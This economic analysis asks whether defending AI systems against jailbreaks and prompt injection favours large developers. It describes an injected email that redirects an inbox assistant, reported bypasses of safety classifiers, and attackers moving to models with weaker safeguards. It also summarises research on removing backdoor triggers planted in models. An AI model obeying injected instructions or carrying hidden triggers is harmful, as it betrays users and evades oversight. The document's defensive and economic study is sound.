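# Is adversarial robustness a scale advantage that concentrates the AI industry?

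## The argument that robustness favours large AI developers

Adversarial robustness is how well a deployed AI system keeps to its rules when someone deliberately tries to make it break them. Any company that offers a chatbot or an AI agent to the public has to work on it, because some users will try. The work takes money and skilled staff, and a company may well get better at it with practice. If large companies can defend their systems better or more cheaply than newcomers can, the need for defence may itself push the industry toward fewer firms.

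### Attacks and defences

Some attackers want the system's help with something harmful, such as writing working malicious code, making a weapon, or producing a few thousand convincing fraud letters. The model should refuse, and the attacker then looks for wording that gets around the refusal. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, so an attacker who finds one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each request. Most victims of this misuse have no contract with the AI company.

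In prompt injection, by contrast, the user is honest, and the attacker hides hostile instructions in something the system reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. For example, an assistant that sorts someone's inbox may read an email with instructions to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger. If it complies, the victim is the company's own customer. Customers therefore have an obvious reason to pay for protection against prompt injection, and a much weaker one to pay for a model that refuses to help other people build weapons.

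Any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse is a safeguard, and developers stack several. Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests. Safety classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests or answers, block those that look harmful. Permission limits stop an agent from, say, sending money without a person's approval, so that a successful injection does less damage. Monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations that no single request would reveal. Account bans shut out the users whom monitoring catches. Red-teaming, meaning paid or invited attacks on the system, finds weaknesses in all of these before others do. Stricter safeguards tend to produce more false positives, harmless requests that get no answer. (A system that refuses everything is perfectly robust and has no customers.)

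Different parties can be responsible for these layers. The developer does the refusal training, while the deployer, who runs the model and offers it to users, handles most of the rest. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its deployer often has no connection to its developer.

### Scale, entry and concentration

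A business has economies of scale when its average cost falls as it grows, usually because it has a fixed cost that stays the same however many customers there are. If a company pays a fixed cost *F* and a further cost *c* for each of *q* customers, its average cost is *F*/*q* + *c*, and the first term shrinks as *q* rises. For example, a safety team that costs $20 million a year would cost 20 cents per user with 100 million users, and $20 per user with one million. A scale advantage is a broader term for any lower cost or better quality that a firm has because it is large.

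A barrier to entry is a cost or handicap that an entrant (a firm trying to join a market) bears and an incumbent (a firm already established there) does not, or no longer does. For example, an incumbent may have made its embarrassing mistakes years ago, when few people were watching, while an entrant has yet to make them.

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Competition authorities commonly measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines as the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. The index approaches zero when many small firms share a market and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. For example, four AI companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the U.S. antitrust agencies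 consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated and presume that a merger adding more than 100 points in such a market is likely to increase market power.

Robustness raises concentration only if the larger companies are the ones that have it. Suppose a run of prompt-injection thefts frightens business customers, the smallest of the four companies cannot fix the problem, and half its customers leave for the largest. The shares become 45, 30, 20 and 5, and the index rises to 3,350. If the smallest company closes and the largest takes all its customers, the index reaches 3,800. But if the thefts hit the largest company instead, and five points of its share go to the smallest, the index falls to 2,750.

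The index would rise by the same 350 points if the smallest company had fallen behind on price, so the rise alone does not show that robustness was the cause. Showing that would require evidence that customers moved after attacks, or toward measurably safer systems, when price and capability were roughly equal. The index also would not capture start-ups that never open because of the cost of defence, since their absence leaves existing market shares unchanged.

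### Why foundation models tend toward few firms anyway

Robustness would be one of many forces that favour large developers. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give the fullest account of the others for foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains once on vast amounts of data and then adapts to many tasks. The initial training is a large fixed cost. Adapting the model to each area of use adds a smaller one, and running it is cheap by comparison. They cite estimates that the computing power alone for Gemini Ultra, a Google model of 2023, cost $130 million, and that such spending grew about threefold a year over fifteen years. If costs grow faster than the market, the market can support fewer and fewer developers.

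The main inputs are also scarce. Computing power depends on a chip industry that Nvidia has dominated. High-quality public text is running out, which favours companies that own large stores of private data, and many publishers now block the programs that collect text for training. Skilled researchers prefer to work where the computing power is, so an entrant often has to pay a premium to hire them from the leaders.

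Korinek and Vipra then ask whether the market might tip toward one or two survivors, as search and social media did. Economies of scale and user inertia push it that way. Network effects are weak, because a chatbot doesn't improve much for existing users when someone new signs up. Data from users helps train the next model, but it is not the main source of quality. To argue that this feedback loop doesn't guarantee dominance, they cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough. They add that a lab with better models can use them to build the next ones faster, an advantage peculiar to AI.

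Their list does not include robustness. They do discuss safety, but their concern is that fierce competition may tempt developers to cut corners on it and that open release may become too dangerous to allow. Still, an advantage in robustness would come from a fixed cost, like that of training, and a learning loop, like that of user data, so Gans's objection applies to it too. A company that can spend $130 million on a single training run is also unlikely to give up over the hypothetical $20 million safety team. If the cost of defence keeps any firms out, they are more likely to be those that avoided the cost of training by building on someone else's open-weight model.

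Some forecasts of concentration in the AI industry have held up better than others. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI had a clear technical lead. By November 2024 they counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. An intermediate version, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024), described concentration at the frontier and intense competition behind it, a view that has held up somewhat better.

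### The market in late 2026

On one measure, the frontier has since become much more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's yearly report on business use of AI, tracks what companies spend on calling models directly from their own software. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's share of that spending rose from 40 to 55 percent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31, while Google's fell from 21 to 9. Adding the squares of those three shares gives an HHI of about 2,770 for 2025 and 4,070 for 2026, and the remaining firms are too small to change either total much.

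Menlo Ventures' figures call for some caution. The firm is an investor in Anthropic, and its report draws on a survey of fewer than 400 American decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, a Chinese news report on the findings. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, by the venture capital firm a16z, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56 percent, twice the 27 percent that Menlo Ventures gives for 2025. The two firms asked different people about somewhat different spending, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, explains that such gaps recur because revenue, volume of text processed, downloads and web traffic each cover only part of the market and cannot be converted into one another. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring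 Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes a dashboard that shows market power beside other indices, including entry and ease of switching. Those two are probably more useful for judging the effect of robustness, since a handicap on newcomers would show up in them first.

Newcomers are still in the market. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from business customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of these businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, had 6.3 percent, up 2.2 points in a month. That is fast growth for a challenger, but SpaceXAI is not a small firm and has an enormous stock of computing power.

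Many smaller firms compete below the leading developers. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on Microsoft's cloud service and on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models. The number of companies and groups offering a model rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, and most of the new ones offered open models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the top share on OpenRouter at some point in the year. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, but drew less than 30 percent of the traffic. Buyers were evidently paying for something that intelligence tests do not capture. Robustness could be part of it, but so could speed, reliability, habit or unease about where a model comes from (Chinese models take 89 percent of what American companies spend on open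 ones, as 岳 reports), and the usage data cannot separate these.

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) considers the structure of the AI market unsettled and outlines four futures, which differ in how much capital a new company needs to enter and whether models become interchangeable. Robustness would probably matter most if models were otherwise interchangeable, because buyers would then have little else to compare except price.

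### Five premises

The full argument that robustness concentrates the AI industry has five premises. Showing that big companies have big safety teams is not enough to establish it.

1. Defence is largely a fixed cost, so a company with more customers pays less per customer.
2. Seeing more attacks improves defence, so a company with more traffic learns faster.
3. What a company learns stays inside it, and rivals cannot read it in a paper, buy it from a supplier or hire it away.
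4. Buyers or regulators reward robustness, whether by paying more for it or by shutting out systems that lack it.
5. Size brings no equal disadvantage, such as drawing more attackers, or better ones.

A temporary advantage does not require all of these conditions. It can come from either fixed costs or learning from attacks, provided that someone rewards the resulting robustness and the disadvantages of size do not cancel it out. Secrecy need not last, because a large developer whose discoveries all leak within a year may still be ahead in any given month.

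The advantage lasts only if large developers keep their defensive methods secret, and this applies to fixed costs as much as to learning. If a specialist supplier can build a good safety classifier and sell it to 500 small deployers, those deployers benefit from the supplier's economies of scale. Attackers must also keep inventing new methods, because otherwise latecomers would eventually learn everything there was to learn. A fixed cost alone would not preserve the advantage, since an entrant that grows fast enough overcomes it.

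A lasting advantage in robustness would concentrate the industry only if buyers kept paying more for robustness beyond a minimum standard, or if that standard were so high that only the largest companies could meet it. If a dozen companies meet the standard and buyers want nothing more, the most robust of them wins few customers by being better.

### Three kinds of scale

"Scale" can mean a large model, a large user base or a large firm, and a company often has one without the others. A five-person start-up can download a very large open-weight model and serve a hundred customers with it. Google is a giant firm but has 9 percent of one important market, according to Menlo Ventures.

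The premises depend on different kinds of scale. Spreading a fixed cost takes many paying customers. Learning from attacks takes a user base with many attackers in it, which a popular free chatbot may have and an expensive tool for accountants may not. The size of the firm determines whether it can pay for defence before customers arrive, so a rich company has this advantage as soon as it enters a new market. None of the five premises depends on the size of the model. If larger models turn out to resist jailbreaks better, anyone able to download one would benefit, and large developers would gain an advantage only to the extent that they alone can afford to train such models, or that they keep them closed.

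### Five questions for older industries

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the record of AI companies defending public systems is short. Email providers, payment companies and social media platforms have spent much longer fighting spam, fraud and forbidden posts from opponents who adapt, and each case can be used to test the argument.

The argument depends on whether defence improves with volume and whether that improvement levels off. It also depends on whether a small operator can buy good defence or share it with others, and whether size attracts attack. Who bears the loss when defence fails matters too, because a company that bears its own losses has a reason to invest that it lacks when others bear them. The easiest question to get wrong is whether defence caused any concentration that followed. A dominant company with an excellent filter may have become dominant for unrelated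 reasons, then used the proceeds to build the filter.

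## What defence costs, and whether size makes it cheaper

The first premise is that defence is largely a fixed cost, and some of it clearly is. A developer pays researchers to design safeguards, trains safety classifiers, hires people to attack the defences, and keeps someone on call to respond when an attack works. Other costs grow with traffic, mainly the computing that classifiers use on every request, the staff who review what the classifiers flag, and the handling of appeals against blocks and bans.

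### Staff, red-teaming and the night shift

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gives some idea of the fixed part of the cost. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company wanted stronger safeguards than on any earlier release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in the month before launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. It gave no headcount, so the doubling could mean ten extra people or a hundred. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes an earlier set of the company's classifiers, has 29 authors, all at Anthropic. This suggests that one safeguard can occupy a few dozen people, though surely not all of them full-time. A large company can also borrow staff from other teams, which a start-up of twenty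 people doesn't have.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* puts the red-teaming before launch at thousands of hours in total, shared among the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and internal teams. Anthropic announced at the launch that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report, had accounted for over 1,000 hours of testing.

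Red-teaming costs less than one might expect. At an assumed $200 an hour, 5,000 hours cost $1 million, and volunteers can cost far less. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a public demonstration of the company's first classifiers. Four of them shared $55,000 in prizes, or about $15 per hour of attack. In an earlier, closed trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours for a top reward of $15,000 that nobody earned. An unknown start-up offering the same prizes would probably attract fewer and less skilled attackers, and a government institute has little reason to spend weeks testing the start-up's chatbot. Red-teaming may therefore favour famous companies more than one would guess from its price.

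These costs are fixed, but a developer has to keep paying them. Cunningham and colleagues tested four successive classifier systems against a total of nearly 1.7 million attempts by red-teamers. When a reported bypass led to a brief suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier within three weeks. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company later revised the model's biology classifier to let more harmless questions through. It says this meant consulting experts, producing new training data, retraining the classifier, and checking that it still caught harmful requests.

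Anthropic is also creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Keeping one person on duty takes 168 hours a week, which requires more than four full-time staff, not counting cover for sick leave.

### The cost of checking every request

Anthropic's first classifiers, which checked the user's request and the model's answer separately, together raised the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. This kind of cost gives large companies no advantage, because a company with ten times the traffic pays ten times as much.

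Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the system's two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This cut the rate of serious jailbreaks by about half but increased computation by half. They then had a smaller classifier screen all traffic and pass only the suspicious part, about a tenth, to the larger one.

The final version screens traffic with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the main model already computes while writing an answer. The probe estimates the probability of harm as σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *x* is those numbers, *w* and *b* are weights set by training, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word). A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. In live traffic, the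 probe flagged about 5.5 percent of exchanges for closer inspection.

| Anthropic's classifier system | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
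| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Taking 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent gives a little under 1 percent, in line with the overhead of roughly 1 percent that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports. The gain in robustness from the last step is less certain than the saving. Red-teamers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the final system, but they would have found only one or two at the previous system's rate, so the difference could be luck. These classifiers covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's classifiers also cover cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and may need more compute.

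This progress makes the first premise more accurate. Research is a fixed cost, and here it removed nearly all of a cost that grows with use. A company that spends $2 billion a year on running its models would save about $450 million a year by cutting the overhead from 23.7 to 1 percent, while a company that spends $20 million would save about $4.5 million. Only the larger company could justify a research team of dozens to achieve this. But Anthropic published the method, and anyone who holds a model's parameters can train a probe on it. A company that rents a closed model cannot, because it has no access to the model's internal activations.

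The amount of human review still grows with traffic. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and blocks 0.05 percent of them, or 5,000. If staff check one blocked request in ten, at five minutes each, the work takes about 42 hours a day. A service with a hundredth of the traffic needs 25 minutes of review a day. The cost per request is the same, although the smaller service may struggle to hire a qualified reviewer for so little time.

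False positives also cost developers money, probably more than the extra computing does. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions at launch, according to Anthropic, and the affected requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. If a small share of those customers had taken their work elsewhere, the lost revenue could easily have exceeded a 1 percent increase in computing costs.

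### An illustrative budget

Suppose, for illustration, that good defence has a fixed cost of $50 million a year, enough for a hundred specialists at $500,000 each, including their equipment. That is 0.5 percent of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 billion a year, but 50 percent for one that takes in $100 million, which no firm could sustain. If running the safeguards costs each firm a further 1 percent of revenue, the large firm spends 1.5 percent in total and the small one 51 percent.

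Suppose a specialist supplier spends the same $50 million and sells protection per request to fifty firms of the smaller size. Each firm covers $1 million of the fixed cost, or 1 percent of its revenue. With another 1 percent for computing and 1 percent for the supplier's profit, each firm pays 3 percent. The small firm still needs a few people of its own to set permissions and deal with incidents, say at $2 million a year, which brings its total to 5 percent. The gap between the two firms' costs shrinks from 49.5 percentage points to 3.5.

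Under the same assumptions, building is cheaper than buying for a firm with revenue *R* (in millions of dollars) if 50/*R* + 0.01 is less than 2/*R* + 0.03, which is true when *R* exceeds 2,400. Firms with revenue above $2.4 billion would therefore build their own defence, and other firms would buy it.

Defence bought from an outside supplier may be worse, however. The supplier cannot put a probe inside a closed model or change the model's refusal training, so it has to run a separate classifier over the whole exchange, which is more expensive. The supplier may also have no product for the newest dangers.

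But a small firm often needs less defence. Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff for Fable 5 because the model could do things that earlier ones could not. Claude Opus 4.6, one of those earlier models, has no safeguards that block cyber misuse. A start-up whose model is no better at hacking than Opus 4.6 has little reason to copy Fable 5's defences. The largest fixed costs therefore fall on frontier developers, who can afford them because they already spend far more on training. For smaller deployers, defence would be a serious barrier only if they had to build everything themselves.

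### When rivals escalate

The illustrative budget takes the $50 million as given. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton asked what happens when firms choose how much to spend. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs are exogenous, meaning technology or law sets them, like the cost of the smallest workable factory. Others, like advertising and research, are endogenous, meaning firms choose to raise them to win customers.

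The difference matters when a market grows. In a standard model of competition, *n* identical firms share a market with yearly sales *S*, and each earns *S*/*n*² before fixed costs. Firms keep entering until that profit just covers the fixed cost *F*, so *n* = √(*S*/*F*). With sales of $10 billion and a fixed cost of $100 million, the market supports 10 firms. If sales grow to $40 billion and the fixed cost stays the same, it supports 20. But if every firm spends four times as much in response, *F* rises to $400 million and the number of firms stays at 10. Sutton argued that this escalation occurs wherever buyers respond strongly to quality that fixed spending can buy. He studied twenty food and drink industries in six countries and found that those with heavy advertising stayed concentrated even in large national markets.

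Defence fits the pattern only if customers switch to the more robust product, if extra fixed spending keeps making it more robust, and if rivals cannot buy the same improvement from a supplier. Protection against prompt injection is the best candidate, because the customer is the victim. Safeguards against misuse are poor candidates, because customers put up with the false positives and gain little in return. Anthropic acknowledges that many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. A company that spent another $50 million making such safeguards stricter might well lose customers.

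If a regulator sets a fixed standard, the cost of meeting it doesn't depend on what rivals spend, and a growing market has room for more firms that meet it. If the regulator instead requires every developer to match the best defence available, the leader's spending sets the minimum for everyone else, and spending escalates again even if customers don't care about robustness.

Attackers can also force a lab to spend more on defence, even if its rivals don't. Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to try hard to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and it aims to make universal jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. The more a jailbreak is worth, the more the defender has to spend. Sutton's mechanism depends on market size, but this one depends on what the model can do, so it would burden a small lab with a frontier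 model as much as a large one.

### Are larger models cheaper to defend?

Everything so far concerns the size of the firm. A large model might also be easier to protect than a small one. Several studies address this question, nearly all using models far smaller than commercial ones.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) mostly studied models that sort text, for example into spam and ordinary email. Size alone gave no reliable protection. On film reviews, the success rate of one attack fell from nearly 100 percent against the smallest model to under 20 percent against the largest. But on spam, one model was easier to attack than another despite being more than fifty times larger.

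Howe and colleagues then tried adversarial training, in which the developer attacks a model, trains it on the attacked examples, and repeats. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing overall, because they use more computing on each example. At every size, when the defender doubled its computing, the attacker could restore its success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it might eventually reverse.

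In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed their data for eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, having registered the method before looking at any outcome. Canale estimated how much computing adversarial training needs, including the search for attacks to train on, to bring the attack's success rate down to 10 percent while keeping accuracy on ordinary text within two percentage points of the original. The estimates were fitted to *B* = *aN*^α, where *B* is the computing needed, *N* the number of parameters, and *a* a constant. The exponent α was 0.60 for spam, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78. It was 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for checking whether two passwords match, and 0.49 for comparing the lengths of words, though the last was too uncertain to classify under the study's own rules.

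An exponent below 1 means that the computing needed for defence grows more slowly than model size, but a larger model still needs more of it. At 0.60, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much defensive computing, and the largest model in the study needed about 33 times as much as the smallest. All the Pythia models were pretrained (given their initial training) on the same large amount of text, so the computing for pretraining grew in proportion to model size. Defensive computing therefore fell from about 0.3 percent of pretraining computing for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. If that held for commercial models, a company that could afford to train a large model could easily afford to harden it, and an entrant with a smaller model would spend less in absolute terms, so this kind of defence would be a poor barrier to entry.

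Even that conclusion is uncertain. Howe and colleagues gave their smallest model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest model in Canale's sample only 5, which probably inflated the cost for small models and lowered the exponent. For the four smallest models, all trained the same way, the interval for the exponent runs from −0.37 to 0.87. The range of model sizes is a bigger problem, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, nearly 400 times as many as the largest model in the reanalysis, and it holds conversations instead of sorting email.

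*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs to make half of 200 harmful requests succeed against three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight chat models. For the type of attack that needed the most computation, the amount rose twentyfold between the model with 0.5 billion parameters and the one with 7 billion, from 20 to 400 trillion operations. For the type that needed the least, it rose only 2.8-fold, from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion, and that attack still succeeded on 94 percent of requests within ten attempts. Attackers can choose the type that needs the least computation, so the twentyfold increase offers little protection.

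The twentyfold figure also overstates the larger model's resistance. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe that model as about fifteen times the size of the smaller one, and computing per query grows roughly in proportion to size, so most of the rise would have happened even if the attacker had needed no extra attempts. The larger model did resist somewhat better, as the compute-intensive attack's success rate within ten attempts fell from 99 to 73 percent. Training made a bigger difference than size against the attack that used the least computing. Against one 8-billion-parameter model, that attack succeeded on 50 percent of requests after the first stage of post-training and on 90 percent after the last.

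A defender can also use more computing on each answer, for instance by letting the model reason for longer. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, found that this helps most when a model is already robust. They tested models that read images as well as text, and added computing by repeating a defensive instruction in the prompt. This raised the number of steps an attack needed from about 6 to 7 for a model with no adversarial training, and from 25 to 63 for the most thoroughly hardened model. A company that has paid once for robust training therefore gets more protection from each further dollar it spends per request, as does anyone who downloads a hardened model.

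Size did not make up for the lack of that training. McDonald and colleagues mostly used small models, but they also tested two unhardened models with 72 and 90 billion parameters. Longer reasoning raised the models' accuracy on attacked images from 13 to 18 percent for one and from 27 to 27.5 percent for the other, and either gain could be due to chance. The small hardened model improved from 62 to 73 percent, though on an easier test with fewer possible answers.

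Two other results in Canale's paper suggest that whether the defender knows the attack matters more than the model's size. No Pythia model trained only against a weak attack, whatever its size, got a stronger attack's success rate below 15 percent. In a separate experiment, Canale planted a behaviour triggered by a secret prompt cue in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour from every model when the defender knew the trigger, but the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five when the defender did not.

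## What a provider learns from the attacks it sees

Canale's planted behaviours were far easier to remove when the defender knew the trigger. A company that serves the public can learn what attackers do by watching them, and a company with more users will usually have more attackers to watch. There is less evidence than one might expect that this improves its defences.

### From a logged request to an updated classifier

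Providers learn from abuse telemetry, the records of attempted misuse they collect from their own traffic and accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a case that shows most of the process. In May 2026 a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study mutations that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but staff investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models and routed their traffic through American servers to hide its origin. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take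 down the relay networks, and shared its findings with other AI labs and governments.

Bans only stop the accounts that investigators have found. To catch the next ones, a provider has to label the logged conversations as training examples and add harmless requests that look similar, so that the classifier learns to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The provider then retrains and retests the classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier.

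The process can break down at any point. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days and, within weeks, was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. A provider can also start from evidence outside its own traffic. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, and then built automated detection based on the account's behavior.

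### What 832 banned accounts showed

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the most detailed public example of this kind of learning. In it, three Anthropic employees analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample doesn't represent everyone the company banned. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack methods, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the actor posed, the help the model gave, and the actual or potential damage.

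Some obvious warning signs were weak predictors of risk. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, and technical skill was no better a predictor. The highest-scoring actor had run a largely autonomous spying campaign against governments in several countries, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The best marker was lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Only 54 accounts used the model for this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

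A small provider could hardly have discovered that. With a hundredth of the cases, it would have seen only eight accounts, and probably none of them would have tried lateral movement. It would still have learned that attackers want help with malware, because two-thirds of the accounts in the study sought it. A handful of cases is enough to reveal the common attacks, so seeing more cases mainly helps a provider find the rare ones.

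Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic then updated its classifiers and probes to detect the techniques associated with high scores, and began developing ways to detect attacks that an AI agent carries out in many steps. On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks some requests, such as those for ransomware, in real time. It sends security work that is more ambiguous through a programme for people who defend systems.

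They do not say how many more attacks the new classifiers catch. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study to 56 percent in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. So the study is good evidence that a large provider uses what it sees, but much weaker evidence that its defences improve as a result. The best measured improvement is still Anthropic's new classifier against the Fable 5 bypass. Work on that classifier began with a report, and a small provider can receive reports too.

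### How long a small provider waits

If an attack pattern appears once in every 100 million requests, a provider with a billion requests a day sees it ten times a day on average, and one with 10 million sees it once every ten days. If attacks arrive at random, the chance of seeing the pattern at least once within *t* days is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the average number of sightings per day. The large provider is almost certain to see it within a day, while the small one has a 63 percent chance of seeing it within ten days and a 95 percent chance within thirty.

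One example of an attack is often not enough to train a classifier. If training takes 100 examples, the large provider collects them in ten days and the small one in about two years and nine months.

By then the attackers will probably be doing something else. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt any malware that they did detect until it got through. To see what this does to the value of learning, suppose that attackers drop a pattern after *T* days, and that a provider needs *r* days from its first sighting to a working classifier. If *T* is greater than *r*, the average number of days on which the provider is protected while the pattern is still in use is

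(*T* − *r*) − (1 − e^(−λ(*T* − *r*)))/λ

and otherwise it is zero. The table below sets *r* at 21 days, roughly the time Anthropic took after the Fable 5 bypass. It generously assumes that one sighting is enough and that the new classifier works perfectly.

| How long attackers use the pattern | Days protected, large provider | Days protected, small provider |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0 | 0 |
| 30 days | 8.9 | 3.1 |
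| 60 days | 38.9 | 29.2 |
| 365 days | 343.9 | 334.0 |

If attackers drop the pattern within three weeks, neither provider gains anything. If they keep using it for a year, the small provider loses only ten days of protection by starting late. The large provider's traffic matters most when a pattern lasts slightly longer than a provider takes to respond. A quick response can also make up for low traffic. If the small provider needed two days to respond instead of 21, it would be protected for 18.6 of the 30 days in the second row, twice as long as the large provider with its 21-day response.

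If both providers took 21 days to respond, about 211 attacks would succeed against the large provider over those 30 days and about three against the small one. The success rate would be 70 percent against the large provider and 90 percent against the small one. A customer choosing between them should care about the percentages, but a government worried about total harm has more reason to look at the large provider.

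All this assumes that the provider recognises every attack. If it recognises only one in a hundred, the large provider waits ten days for its first useful sighting and the small one waits 1,000. Improving detection a hundredfold shortens the wait as much as a hundredfold increase in traffic. More traffic doesn't make attacks easier to pick out. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand would give the large provider a million false alarms a day along with its ten real attacks, and the small provider would face the same ratio.

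### Attackers choose where to go

Attackers want a capable model, which draws them to the leading developers, but they also want weak safeguards, which may send them elsewhere. Only one case of misuse that Anthropic describes involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have its strongest safeguards. In that case, Zhipu, a Chinese developer that wanted to train its own model on the answers of American ones, tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities and gave up. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American lab's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

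Good defence can therefore deprive a provider of attacks to learn from. In the example above, if attackers favoured the small provider enough to make the pattern ten times as common in its traffic, its average wait would fall from ten days to one. This would help only if the small provider kept logs and had someone to read them.

Attacks also come in clusters. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The provider targeted by such an attacker can see many methods in a single test, while a provider the attacker ignores learns nothing from it. So for sophisticated attacks, what a provider learns probably depends more on how many determined groups target it than on how many requests it handles. Popular and capable models attract more of both, but ten times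 the traffic doesn't necessarily bring ten times as many such groups.

### When more data stops helping

Data-enabled learning is economists' general term for improving a product by learning from customers' data. *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, models competition between firms whose products improve this way. In their model, the firm with more data doesn't always win. Its advantage depends on the shape of the learning curve, how much more data it has, and what customers believe about the firms' prospects.

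Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning that improves the product for everyone from learning that improves it only for the customer who supplied the data. Abuse telemetry mostly helps everyone, because an attack from one account can improve a classifier that protects the whole service. Spotting a stolen password depends more on the individual customer, because the provider has to know what that customer's traffic normally looks like. That knowledge usually doesn't transfer when the customer moves to another provider.

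*When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, a 2020 article for managers by the same two economists, contrasts smart thermostats with driver-assistance systems. A thermostat learns a household's habits within days, so extra data soon adds little. A driver-assistance system keeps benefiting from data on rarer and rarer situations, because mistakes on the road are so serious. Defence against misuse has some of both, since extra data soon adds little against common jailbreaks but keeps helping against rare, dangerous campaigns.

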